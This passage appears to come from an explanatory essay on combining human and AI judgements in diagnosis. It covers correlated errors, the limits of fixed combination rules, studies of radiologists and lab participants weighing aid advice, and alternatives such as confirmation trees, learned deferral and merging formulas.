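| 0.67 | 3.00 | 93.3% |

At a correlation of 0.5, nearly all of the benefit of combining the two opinions is gone. At two-thirds, the user's opinion adds nothing, although the user alone is still right 84% of the time. This is because the best weight for the user's opinion is proportional to d₁ − r d₂, which here is 2 − 3r and reaches zero when r is two-thirds. In general, the weaker party's opinion adds nothing when r equals the ratio of the smaller d′ to the larger.

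Above that point, the weight on the user's evidence turns negative, and the team's d′ rises again. The user's evidence is then useful mainly for correcting the aid's score for the error that both parties share. A pair could exploit this in theory, but a doctor would need very good data before treating their own suspicion as a reason to think the patient is healthy.

The formula also shows why an imperceptible feature can be worth more than another look at the visible ones. Suppose a doctor with a d′ of 2 asks an equally skilled colleague to read the same scan, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they look for the same signs. Together they reach a d′ of 2.31. An aid whose errors were independent of the doctor's would need a d′ of only 1.15 to help as much. Alone, that aid would be right 72% of the time and the colleague 84%. A hospital that ranked its options by accuracy alone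 would therefore choose the colleague, even if the aid were much cheaper.

Human examiners share errors, as the salivary-gland study found, and an aid that uses different features is more likely to avoid them. But an aid trained to predict radiologists' verdicts, instead of later diagnoses, would learn to reproduce their mistakes, whatever features it used.

The user may also have information that the aid lacks. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making to Investigate Human-ML Complementarity* (Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, 2022) lists access to different information among the reasons to expect complementarity. Its example is a doctor who can see a patient's physical condition, which is hard to encode for a machine. It also notes that some experiments remove this advantage by giving the person and the model the same inputs. A poor result in such an experiment is weak evidence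 about a doctor who has examined the patient.

### Why no fixed rule is safe

Users seldom know the correlation. They may know only that the aid's probabilities and their own are calibrated, which is not enough to combine them sensibly. For the patient to whom the doctor and the aid each gave a 30% risk, the combined risk is 62% if their evidence was independent. If both relied on the same sign, the second opinion adds nothing and the risk is still 30%. The more likely diagnosis therefore depends on how their evidence was related, even though the reported numbers are the same.

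Choosing the wrong assumption can make a user and an aid less accurate together than either is alone. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 10 are sick. The doctor and the aid both judge by the same single visible sign. Both give a 30% risk to the 20 patients who have it, of whom 6 are sick. Both give a 5% risk to the other 80, of whom 4 are sick. Either alone would call everyone healthy and make 10 errors. A doctor who multiplied the two likelihood ratios would call all 20 patients with the sign sick and make 18 errors.

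Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that all but a narrow class of fixed rules have a problem of this kind. They consider rules that take each party's calibrated probability and return a yes or no, and call a rule reliable if it is always at least as accurate as the less accurate party. This is a low standard, since a rule can meet it without improving on either party. The only reliable rules always follow the same party, except possibly when another party is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities and trusting the more confident party are both unreliable.

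The proof takes a pair of probabilities at which the rule disagrees with one of the parties, and constructs a group of patients with those probabilities for whom the rule is wrong. It then adds other patients to keep both parties calibrated. The following example of 34 patients, built in the same way, is a counterexample to the rule that averages the two probabilities and diagnoses the disease if the average is above 50%.

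| Patients | Actual condition | Doctor's probability | Aid's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Healthy | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | Sick | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 12 | Sick | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | Healthy | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | Sick | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| 12 | Sick | 80% | 100% | 90% |

The doctor and the aid are both calibrated. For example, the doctor gives a 40% probability to five patients, of whom two are sick, and an 80% probability to fifteen, of whom twelve are sick. The doctor alone would make five errors, missing the two sick patients at 40% and wrongly diagnosing the three healthy ones at 80%. The aid alone would also make five. Averaging would produce six, because it labels all six healthy patients sick.

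A probability can be calibrated overall but badly wrong once the other party's opinion is known. The aid's 80% is correct on average, but none of the patients it rates at 80% is sick if the doctor rates them at 40%. Peng and colleagues stress that even a prediction of 95% gives no guarantee, for the same reason. But if a calibrated aid gives a prediction of 100%, every such patient is sick, whatever anyone else thinks. In the example, a doctor who overruled themselves only when the aid's prediction was certain would make three errors instead of five, though few medical aids could justify such certainty. Peng and colleagues compare this rule to automated line calls in tennis, where officials leave the decision to the machine when its call is certain.

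The theorem describes the worst case and does not show that combining opinions usually fails. It also depends on scoring yes-or-no decisions. Peng and colleagues note that when probabilities are scored by their squared distance from the truth, averaging can never do worse than the less accurate party. In the example, the averaged probabilities have a mean squared error of 0.08, compared with 0.11 for either party, even though they lead to more wrong diagnoses. Averaging is therefore safer for a doctor who passes on a probability for someone else to weigh than for one who must turn it into a diagnosis.

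Two kinds of extra knowledge can make a combination rule work. One is knowing that the parties' judgements are independent. Independence explains why majority votes succeed in Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about jurors who are each more likely to be right than wrong. Peng and colleagues doubt that anyone can generally ensure independence between a person and an algorithm. The other is knowing how the two parties' judgements relate, which can be learned from cases where both gave a judgement and the outcome is known. In the 34-patient example, such records would show that the patient is always healthy when one party says 40% and the other says 80%, and a rule based on the records would make no errors. Researchers use similar records to train systems that decide whether the person or the machine should handle a case.

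Separate accuracy figures for the doctor and the aid cannot show this. The REDMOD study's hit rates, for instance, do not show how many of the cancers missed by the radiologists were found by the program.

### Gains that survive uncertainty about the aid

A user without such records might still benefit from an aid if they can rule out the worst possibilities. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask what a user must be willing to assume. In their main model, the user predicts a quantity and knows how accurate their own predictions are. They also know how the aid's predictions vary with their own, which they can easily learn by asking the aid about many cases. The user does not know how closely the aid's predictions track the truth, because outcomes are hard to observe.

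If the user knew everything, almost any new information from the aid would help. Byun and Wilder prove that, under uncertainty, two assumptions guarantee an improvement over the user's own predictions. The first is that the aid's predictions have at least some minimum positive relationship with the truth, and the second is that its errors are uncorrelated with the user's or tend to offset them.

The rule that achieves this uses only the part of the aid's prediction that the user could not have anticipated. Suppose a user puts the chance of an event at 60%, and the aid usually predicts about 65% when the user estimates 60%. If the aid predicts 85% this time, the unanticipated part is 20 points. The user then raises their estimate by a cautious fraction of those 20 points, perhaps a fifth, and answers 64%. The fraction must be small enough to improve the answer even if the aid is only as informative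 as the user assumes in the worst case.

If the errors may be positively correlated, a guarantee is possible only when

γ < δ × (noise in the user's predictions ÷ total variation in the user's predictions)

δ is the weakest relationship with the truth that the aid might have, and γ is the largest overlap in errors that might exist, both measured as covariances. Suppose δ is 0.5. If noise makes up half the variation in the user's predictions, the overlap must be below 0.25. For a more skilled user whose predictions are only one-fifth noise, it must be below 0.1. The better the user, the less shared error they can tolerate before the aid's advice stops being a safe improvement. Byun and Wilder remark that using the aid under positive correlation essentially reflects a weakness in the human's ability, which they regard as a step towards automation.

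They then measured the correlation between people's errors and those of two language models, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social-science survey experiments.

The ForecastBench figure may exaggerate how alike the forecasters are. A surprising event makes nearly every forecast wrong in the same direction, so forecasters' errors will tend to be correlated even if they share no information. But whatever the cause of the correlation, a user who wants help with surprising events gains little from an aid that also gets them wrong.

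Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models' errors more useful by giving the models different instructions, such as to correct likely human mistakes or to argue against the obvious answer. Only one of the 12 combinations of instruction and task made the correlation negative. Contrarian instructions on the survey experiments lowered it to −0.34, and combining the model's predictions with people's then reduced the squared error by about 6%. This was a larger gain than the model's ordinary predictions gave, even though the contrarian predictions were less accurate on their own. On ForecastBench, the same instructions halved the correlation to 0.50 and made the model much more accurate, but the combination was hardly better than the human forecasts after calibration.

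Language models learn largely from what people have written, which may be one reason they make mistakes similar to people's. There is less reason to expect a program trained on the texture of scans and on later diagnoses to share a radiologist's errors. The argument for using it alongside a radiologist would be much stronger if a study measured how much their errors overlap on the same patients.

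## What do people do with advice they cannot check?

In theory, a person who is right 84% of the time and an aid that is right 93% of the time can together reach about 96%. Bartlett and McCarley created almost exactly this situation in a laboratory, and their participants reached about 90%, which is less than they would have scored by copying the aid.

### Sorting a mineral by eye

The participants imagined they were geologists sorting a fictional mineral into an orange strain and a blue strain. Each sample was a square of tiny orange and blue dots. Each dot had a 52% chance of being orange in the orange strain and a 48% chance in the blue one, so the two strains looked very similar. On some trials, an aid's verdict appeared before the sample. According to the instructions, the aid tested the sample's chemical properties and was correct 93% of the time.

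The participants could not check the aid's evidence because a chemical property is not visible in a pattern of dots. A computer simulated the chemical test by drawing each verdict from a bell curve whose position depended on the true strain. This gave the aid a d′ of 3 and made its errors conditionally independent of the participants' errors. The participants knew how accurate the aid was and learned after every sample whether their own answer was right, but a doctor rarely has either kind of information.

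After some practice, each participant sorted 100 samples alone and 100 with the aid. In the first experiment, the aid displayed a colour and a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the second, it displayed only the colour. The third repeated the first, but participants gained five points for each correct answer and lost five for each mistake. The table shows how much the aid raised participants' d′ and how far they remained below both the d′ of whichever was better alone, the participant or the aid, and the highest d′ that anyone could achieve with what the aid displayed.

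| Experiment | Participants | What the aid displayed | Gain in d′ | Shortfall from the better of the two | Shortfall from the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Colour and strength | 0.48 | 0.37 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 37 | Colour only | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 36 | Colour and strength, with points for accuracy | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

Participants made about 16 mistakes in every 100 samples on their own and about 10 with the aid. The aid was wrong about 7 times in 100, so copying it would have left about 7 mistakes, and at least 3 of the participants' 10 must have come from overruling correct advice. Perfect use of the strength numbers would have reduced the mistakes to 3 or 4.

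In the third experiment, the shortfall from the better of the two was slightly too uncertain to meet the researchers' standard for a credible difference. When they pooled all three experiments, the shortfall was 0.29 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.41), so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Why the participants did not gain more

When the aid indicated orange, participants needed less evidence of their own to answer orange, as they should according to the theory. But Bartlett and McCarley estimated that participants moved their thresholds only about half as far as they should have. If everyone had moved exactly half as far, they would still have been right about 93% of the time, so some participants probably moved much less than others.

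Another explanation fits the data equally well. Each participant may have had a fixed tendency to defer to the aid when they disagreed with it, however sure they were of their own answer. For this to match the results, some people would have to defer almost every time and others almost never, with no typical rate in between. Bartlett and McCarley think this is less likely, partly because people also move their thresholds too little in tasks without an aid, for example when true cases become more common.

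Participants who saw the strength numbers did no better than those who saw only a colour, though the numbers should have helped. The formula for graded advice gives odds of about 600 to 1 that the aid was right at a strength of 2.14, but less than 2 to 1 at a strength of 0.2. Participants could have used a crude rule, such as copying the aid when the number was high and trusting their own eyes otherwise.

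One possible reason is that the instructions said only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be correct, not how much more likely. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2019) tested this by presenting the strength as a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a verbal description or a combination of words and a visual display. Performance was similar in every format. Difficulty choosing the right weights is also an unlikely cause, because weighting both opinions equally would have come close to the best possible result. In their earlier paper, Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants may have avoided the effort of remembering a number on every trial.

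The problem is worse with more accurate aids. In a later experiment with the same kind of dots, participants used aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two more accurate aids improved their performance and the 60% aid did not, but participants came closest to the best possible use of the 60% aid and fell furthest short with the most accurate ones. This makes sense because users should give very little weight to an aid that is right only 60% of the time. Compared with making the best possible use of the aid, a user who is right 84% of the time alone would make less than one extra mistake in 100 cases by ignoring the 60% aid, and almost 14 by ignoring the 96% aid.

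### Radiologists and an aid for chest X-rays

Students sorting dots have little expertise to contribute, and their mistakes have no serious consequences. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 professional radiologists diagnosing 324 patients from old records. The aid, CheXpert, was a neural network trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each condition without marking any place on the image, so a radiologist who disagreed could look at the X-ray again but could not see what had led to the number.

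Each radiologist worked under four conditions. They always had the X-ray, either alone or with the aid's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most radiologists saw different patients in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers. A further 35 read each X-ray first without the aid and then with it. In these last two groups, the researchers could compare the same person's opinion of the same patient with and without advice.

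The aid was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its probabilities, they moved their own estimates about 18% closer to the aid's, but their average accuracy did not improve and they took about 4% longer. By contrast, the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they could use extra information when it came in a familiar form.

Distrust of the aid does not seem to be the reason. Before starting, the radiologists read about its performance and saw its output for 50 example patients. In a survey at the end, only 16% considered it inaccurate. The researchers also offered some of them a bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference.

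The average effect was close to zero because gains and losses almost cancelled out. The aid helped when it gave a probability close to zero and did harm when it gave an uncertain, mid-range one. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who were confident that a condition was absent.

### How people can underweight advice and count it twice

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern by two mistakes, which they measured with a version of Bayes' rule that gives each source a weight:

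log odds after advice = b × log likelihood ratio of the aid's output + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

For a perfect reasoner, b and d are both 1, and the likelihood ratio accounts for any overlap between the aid's evidence and the radiologist's. In the model that best fitted the data, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the aid's evidence about a quarter of the correct weight. They also treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

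A radiologist can make both mistakes because they concern different steps. The radiologist can misjudge what the aid's output implies by counting the same evidence twice, and then give that mistaken implication too little weight, even though double counting usually means relying on evidence too much.

For example, suppose that 20% of patients have a certain lung condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the risk at 60%, while the aid gives 30%. On its own, 30% is mild evidence for the condition, because it is higher than the starting risk of 20%. If the aid's evidence were independent, it would multiply the odds by about 1.7 and raise the radiologist's estimate to 72%.

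But the aid has analysed the same shadow. If it usually gives patients with such shadows a much higher probability, 30% suggests that this shadow is probably harmless. Records of similar patients might show that only 40% have the condition, in which case the radiologist should lower the estimate of 60%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues found, the radiologist would instead raise it slightly, to 62%.

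Underweighting alone could not produce the harm the study found. Someone who only underweights advice still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, so they change a decision only when they should. Treating overlapping evidence as independent can move them in the wrong direction. The researchers sorted the readings by the effect this second mistake should have, and compared the actual results with those of a perfect reasoner. Error here means the gap between a radiologist's probability and the correct answer, which counts as 0% or 100%.

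| Effect of treating the aid's evidence as independent | Share of readings | Actual change in error with the aid | Estimated change for a perfect reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25% | −9.5 points | −20.8 points |
| Moves the right way, but may go too far | 52% | +3.2 points | −1.0 point |
| Moves the wrong way | 23% | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |

The actual changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost zero. A perfect reasoner would have reduced the average error by about 8 points, from about 22.

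Correcting only one of the mistakes could make a doctor's estimate worse. If the radiologist in the example learned to give the aid full weight but still treated its evidence as independent, the estimate would rise to 72% when it should fall to 40%. Encouraging doctors to trust an aid more is therefore risky unless they also understand how much its evidence overlaps with theirs.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a related conclusion from a mathematical model of a person who may be imperfect at combining the AI's information with their own. In the model, the effect of assistance depends partly on how much the AI adds to what the person already knows. An aid that responds to an imperceptible feature may add more than one that responds to the same shadow as the radiologist. Treating its evidence as independent would then be less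 of a mistake, and underweighting it would do more harm. If a doctor gave an alert from REDMOD, the pancreatic-cancer program, a weight of 0.26, the alert would raise a 1% risk to only 1.4%, instead of almost 4% at full weight.

The study could not test this directly, because its correct answers came from a panel of five chest specialists who had looked at the same X-rays and clinical histories. Agarwal and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that most chest conditions have no definitive test, and that doctors order follow-up tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. They found similar results when they defined the correct answer in other ways. But if the aid had detected a disease from a feature no specialist could see, the panel would probably have missed the disease, and the study would have counted the aid as wrong. The results are good evidence of how radiologists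 respond to an unexplained number, but much weaker evidence of what they would gain from a feature they cannot perceive.

### Averaging with a fixed weight

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people tend to average their own prediction with an algorithm's, using the same weight in every case, whether or not they have valuable information that the algorithm lacks. They call this naïve advice-weighting.

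For example, suppose an aid estimates a 10% risk of a complication for each of two patients, and the doctor estimates 50% for both. The doctor's estimate for the first patient is a guess from the same records the aid used. The estimate for the second takes account of chest pain that the patient has only just mentioned. The doctor should move most of the way towards 10% for the first patient and stay close to 50% for the second. Averaging the two numbers gives 30% for both, which is too high for the first patient and too low for the second.

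This habit could contribute to the pattern among the radiologists. Giving the aid's advice a fixed weight pulls a well-founded opinion towards it as strongly as a guess, so the habit would tend to help people who are unsure and harm those with good reason to be confident.

A doctor can often tell when they have information that the aid lacks, such as chest pain that is not yet in the patient's records. It is much harder to tell when the aid has information that the doctor lacks, especially if it responds to a feature the doctor cannot perceive. The aid's stated confidence is then one of the few clues to how much weight its advice deserves, but participants in the dot experiments did not use this clue.

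### Aids that make unfamiliar mistakes

An aid can contribute more when its mistakes differ from its user's, but those mistakes may look absurd to the user. Suppose a person and an aid each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the aid is right about all 40 that the person misses. Someone who always knew which to believe would answer every question correctly, but all 40 of the aid's mistakes would be on questions the person gets right.

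Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested how people respond to such aids. They first asked 305 people to judge whether someone in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would commit another crime, or whether a speed dater wanted to see their date again. They used the answers to identify which cases people found hard, then built artificial aids by changing some of the correct answers. Some aids were wrong only about the cases people found hardest, some only about the easiest ones, and others about cases chosen at random. For each task, the three kinds of aid were equally accurate.

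Another 596 people made a prediction, saw an aid's answer, then decided whether to change their prediction. They learned the correct answers for the first 25 cases but not the last 25. Those first answers let them see what kinds of mistakes their aid made. The table shows how they responded when the aid disagreed with them. The last two columns are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

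| Where the aid made mistakes | How often it disagreed | How often people then switched | Switched when the aid was right | Switched when the aid was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases people find hard | 26% | 43% | 47% | 34% |
| Random cases | 44% | 31% | 37% | 21% |
| Cases people find easy | 57% | 26% | 36% | 12% |

Participants rated the aids with human-like mistakes as more useful, accurate and predictable than those that failed on easy cases, although all were equally accurate. They did not rate the human-like aids as significantly more useful or accurate than those with random mistakes. This suggests that they marked aids down for strange mistakes more than they rewarded them for familiar ones.

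The aids that failed on easy cases still improved people's accuracy slightly more, because they disagreed with people more often and so had more chances to correct a mistake. But this difference was barely statistically significant, and participants gained a smaller share of the improvement these aids could have given them.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues chose extreme examples and recruited members of the public online instead of professionals. A real aid that uses an imperceptible feature would probably be more like the random one, with mistakes that have little to do with what its user finds hard. Even so, its user might mistake good advice for a strange error. When REDMOD flags a scan that looks normal to a radiologist, it seems to have failed on an easy case. Participants in the experiment learned within seconds whether their aid had been right, but the radiologist might have to wait more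 than a year, and may have stopped taking the alerts seriously by then.

### When people rely too much

People can also follow advice that they should reject. Bartlett and McCarley cite mammography research by Alberdi and colleagues as an example of how people can do worse with an aid than without one. In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, even the aids with random errors led people to abandon a correct answer about a fifth of the time.

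The same participants rejected most of the good advice that contradicted them. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad will accept some bad advice and reject some good advice, so over-reliance and under-reliance are not always opposite attitudes to machines.

Participants resisted bad advice best on easy cases, presumably because they had strong evidence of their own, and worst when the aid failed on the same hard cases as they did. People advised on the basis of a feature they cannot perceive are closer to the second situation, since a normal-looking pancreas is only weak evidence that a patient has no early cancer.

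Research on people's attitudes to algorithms has produced mixed results. Logg, Minson and Moore (*Algorithm appreciation*, 2019) found in six experiments that members of the public followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that most studies have found the opposite preference, known as algorithm aversion. They describe an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people who saw an algorithm and a person make the same mistake lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly. These findings may be compatible if people favour algorithms at first but stop once they see them fail.

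A preference for algorithms over people does not show that anyone relies on algorithms too much. Someone who gives an algorithm 40% of the weight and a human adviser 30% prefers the algorithm, but still underuses it if it deserves 60%. To identify over-reliance, researchers need to know how much weight the advice deserves, which depends on the skill of the person and the algorithm and on how much their errors overlap. Bartlett and McCarley could calculate that weight because they had built the aid themselves. For most medical aids, nobody has measured the overlap, so a hospital whose doctors follow half of an aid's alerts cannot tell from that figure whether they are following too many or too few.

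## Which divisions of labour work better than advice?

If people give the wrong weight to evidence they cannot see, one remedy is to stop asking them to weigh it. A hospital could collect the doctor's and the AI's judgements separately and use a fixed procedure to reach a decision. It could also assign each case to either the doctor or the AI, or show the doctor the AI's advice only when it is likely to help.

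### Two people and a machine

In the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge a case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without advice, and that answer is final.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with ordinary advice in ten datasets containing over 41,000 human judgements. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopies and spotting deepfake videos. Each dataset had judgements from people with and without AI advice. The researchers worked out what the tree would have answered for every possible pair of unadvised people. The tree was more accurate than the advised people in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled advantage of 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

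Nobody ran the tree live, so its results don't reflect any carelessness that might set in when the first person knows a colleague will settle disagreements. The tree also used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the advised people worked alone, so some of the tree's advantage may come from the extra person.

The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The table shows how often each procedure then reached the right answer.

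| | AI right (21% of all cases) | AI wrong (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Person who sees the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| Second person in the tree | 71% | 47% |

Advised people usually kept their own answer, which helped only when the AI was wrong. On these figures, people and the AI would disagree in 34 of 100 cases. Advised people would settle about 17 or 18 of those correctly and the tree 21, but copying the AI every time would also settle 21 correctly. An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), tested the tree on six datasets, and the tree was less accurate than the AI alone in every one. It was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. The best argument for using the tree instead of the AI alone may be that a person approves every decision.

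The tree does best when everyone's errors are independent. If each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, the tree's accuracy is then

h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The three terms cover the cases where both the first person and the AI are right, only the first person is right, and only the AI is right. For people who are right 84% of the time and an aid that is right 93% of the time, the total is 0.781 + 0.049 + 0.125, or about 96%. The tree would need a second person in 21% of cases. Participants in the dot experiments, who had almost the same skill and an equally good aid, reached only about 90%.

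If the second person always made the same mistakes as the first, the tree would be right only 84% of the time, no better than one person. The same would happen if the aid always gave the first person's answer, because there would be no disagreements to settle. In five of the six datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people's answers were more closely related to each other than to the AI's.

### Outvoting a correct aid

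The tree amounts to a majority vote in which people have two of the three votes. The aid can therefore change the outcome only if the two people would have disagreed. When an aid uses a feature people cannot perceive, its most valuable alerts may be about patients whom every doctor would judge healthy.

Suppose 100 patients have early pancreatic cancer. The scans of 40 contain a sign that any radiologist would recognise, and the other 60 scans contain only a texture that no radiologist can see. The AI aid flags 70% of each group.

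| Procedure | Found among the 40 with a visible sign | Found among the other 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Aid alone | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Accurate confirmatory test if either is suspicious | 40 | 42 | 82 |

The tree finds no more cancers than one radiologist. The aid correctly flags 42 patients whose scans look normal, but the second radiologist sees the same normal-looking scans as the first and overrules the aid each time. A confirmatory test would find these cancers if the tumours were large enough to detect. But about 25% of healthy people would also be tested, if false alarms were independent and occurred at rates of 8% for the radiologist and 19% for the aid.

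Making the aid more sensitive would not improve the tree, because two radiologists who saw nothing would overrule the aid even if it flagged everyone. A more skilled second person helps when the evidence is visible. Berger and colleagues found that the tree's advantage over advice grew to between 5.6 and 17 points when the second person came from the most accurate third. Choosing a more skilled radiologist would not help with a texture that nobody can perceive.

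One of the ten datasets came close to this situation. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87%. The formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 70%, far below the AI's. The researchers also compared the tree with AI advice that came with an explanation, in 16 versions across four datasets. The tree did worse in three of these comparisons, all on the hotel reviews.

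### Choosing who decides each case

In learned deferral, a model sends each case to either the person or the machine, and the recipient decides alone. Madras and colleagues introduced the method in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Developers train the model on past cases for which they know both the person's answer and the correct one. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the rule that minimises errors, which is to send case x to the person when

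P(person is right, given x) ≥ P(machine's best answer is right, given x)

For example, suppose the machine is 70% confident that a scan is healthy. The scan should go to a radiologist if radiologists have been right on 80% of scans with the same texture, but the machine should decide if they have been right on only 60%. The radiologist never has to see the texture or weigh the machine's opinion.

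The rule depends on an up-to-date estimate of the person's reliability, but most such systems assume reliability never changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists' false-alarm rate on mammograms rose from about 17% in the early morning to 28% in the late morning. Their own system adjusts to the person's recent record of right and wrong answers. It was more accurate than ordinary deferral on three tasks, though the people in these tests were simulated. In a hospital it would also need prompt feedback, because a radiologist's errors this morning are little use for planning the afternoon if the cancers they missed will take a year to appear.

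Deferral also wastes evidence, because it uses only one party's judgement in each case. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows how serious this can be with an example, adapted here to medicine. Suppose there are four equally common diseases, each corresponding to a different combination of scan texture (fine or coarse) and pain (present or absent). A machine can see the texture, and a doctor can find out whether the patient has pain. Each can narrow the diagnosis to two diseases, so each is right half the time. No rule for choosing between them can do better than 50%, because the texture doesn't indicate whose guess is right. If the doctor told the machine whether the patient had pain, the diagnosis would always be correct.

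Pugnana and colleagues therefore propose a system that prompts people for information when their input is predicted to help most, instead of handing them the whole decision. This suits cases where a doctor knows something about the patient that the scan doesn't show.

Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and Eric Topol proposed a broader separation of roles in a 2025 editorial. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, outlines their three models. In the first, AI prepares material such as a summary of the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist starts, and AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up. In the third, AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and both work on the rest. The editorial calls for pilot programmes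 to test these models.

Under case allocation, AI could clear the scans it judges normal and pass the rest to a radiologist. If AI flags a scan because of a feature the radiologist cannot perceive, the radiologist still has to judge a scan that looks normal, which is the original problem. The radiologist also never sees the scans AI clears. In the example of 100 cancers, these would include scans from 12 patients with a visible sign that any radiologist would have recognised. Sending flagged patients straight to a confirmatory test would mean no radiologist has to judge a flagged scan that looks normal, but AI would still clear those 12 patients.

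### Showing advice only when it should help

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, left the final decision to the person but trained a model to decide when to show advice. They recruited 1,096 people online to estimate the risk that defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release. Participants gave their own estimate first. Some then always saw an algorithm's estimate, while others saw it only when the model predicted that the algorithm's estimate was more accurate than their own. Participants could revise their answer whenever they saw advice.

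The table gives each group's average score, which is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| At random times | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.770 |
| When the model predicted it would help | 0.781 |
| Whenever it really was more accurate | 0.825 |

By this measure, selective advice was slightly better than constant advice but not as good as the algorithm alone, which scored about 0.80. On a measure based on unsquared error, people with selective advice did better than the algorithm. The model's choice to show or withhold advice was correct 74% of the time, and the last row shows how much the results could have improved if every choice had been correct.

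Selective advice also led to fewer false alarms but more misses. When Noti and Chen counted any estimate above 30% as high risk, the false-alarm rate was 23% with selective advice and 38% with constant advice. People missed 51% of true cases with selective advice and 42% with constant advice. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.7 for selective advice and 0.5 for constant advice, so selective advice helped people tell true cases from the rest but made them more reluctant to call anyone high risk. In cancer screening, where a miss can be much worse than a false alarm, a hospital would need to lower the threshold.

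People who saw selective advice moved 81% of the way towards it on average, compared with 32% for those who always saw advice. Selective advice could therefore help when people would otherwise ignore an aid's good advice. However, people who saw advice at random times moved 77% of the way towards it. They seem to have deferred more because advice was rare, whether or not it was good, so selective advice could do harm if the model selected it badly.

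### Letting a formula do the weighing

A formula can also combine the two opinions, so that the doctor supplies a judgement but does not have to decide how much weight the aid deserves. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, describe one way to do this:

1. Sort past cases into groups that the available algorithms cannot divide any further. In the simplest version, each group contains the cases to which an aid gave the same score.
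2. Within each group, use the records to fit the formula: predicted risk = γ + β × person's judgement.
3. For a new patient, find the right group and enter the doctor's judgement, which is 1 for "sick" and 0 for "healthy".

Suppose the aid gives a group of patients a 35% risk. Doctors judged half of them sick, and 50% of those turned out to have the disease, compared with 20% of the rest. Then γ is 0.2 and β is 0.3, so the formula gives a new patient in this group a risk of 50% if the doctor judges them sick and 20% if not. The average squared error falls from 0.2275 to 0.205. If the doctor's judgement adds no information in a group, β is zero and the formula gives every patient in that group the same risk.

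This method uses records of how the two judgements relate, which the no-free-lunch theorem suggests are necessary. It suits imperceptible features well because the doctor reports only what they can see. The earlier estimate of a 2.5% risk for a patient with a REDMOD alert and a normal-looking scan assumed that the program's errors were independent of the radiologist's. A merging formula would instead use the observed share of such patients who developed cancer. But it would need a lot of data. Among 10,000 people with a 1% risk, only about 11 would have a cancer that the radiologist suspected and REDMOD missed, even if the radiologist's and REDMOD's errors were independent.

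Alur and colleagues tested part of this approach on 500 chest X-rays. Radiologists were no better overall than eight algorithms at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung. But all eight algorithms diagnosed a collapse in the same 148 X-rays, so their diagnoses did not distinguish between these patients. Three radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients in this group who did not have a collapsed lung, and recognised 73% to 93% of those who did. Their d′ in this group was therefore between about 0.5 and 0.8, while the algorithms' was zero. As in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, other radiologists supplied the correct answers, so an algorithm got no credit for detecting anything those radiologists could not see.

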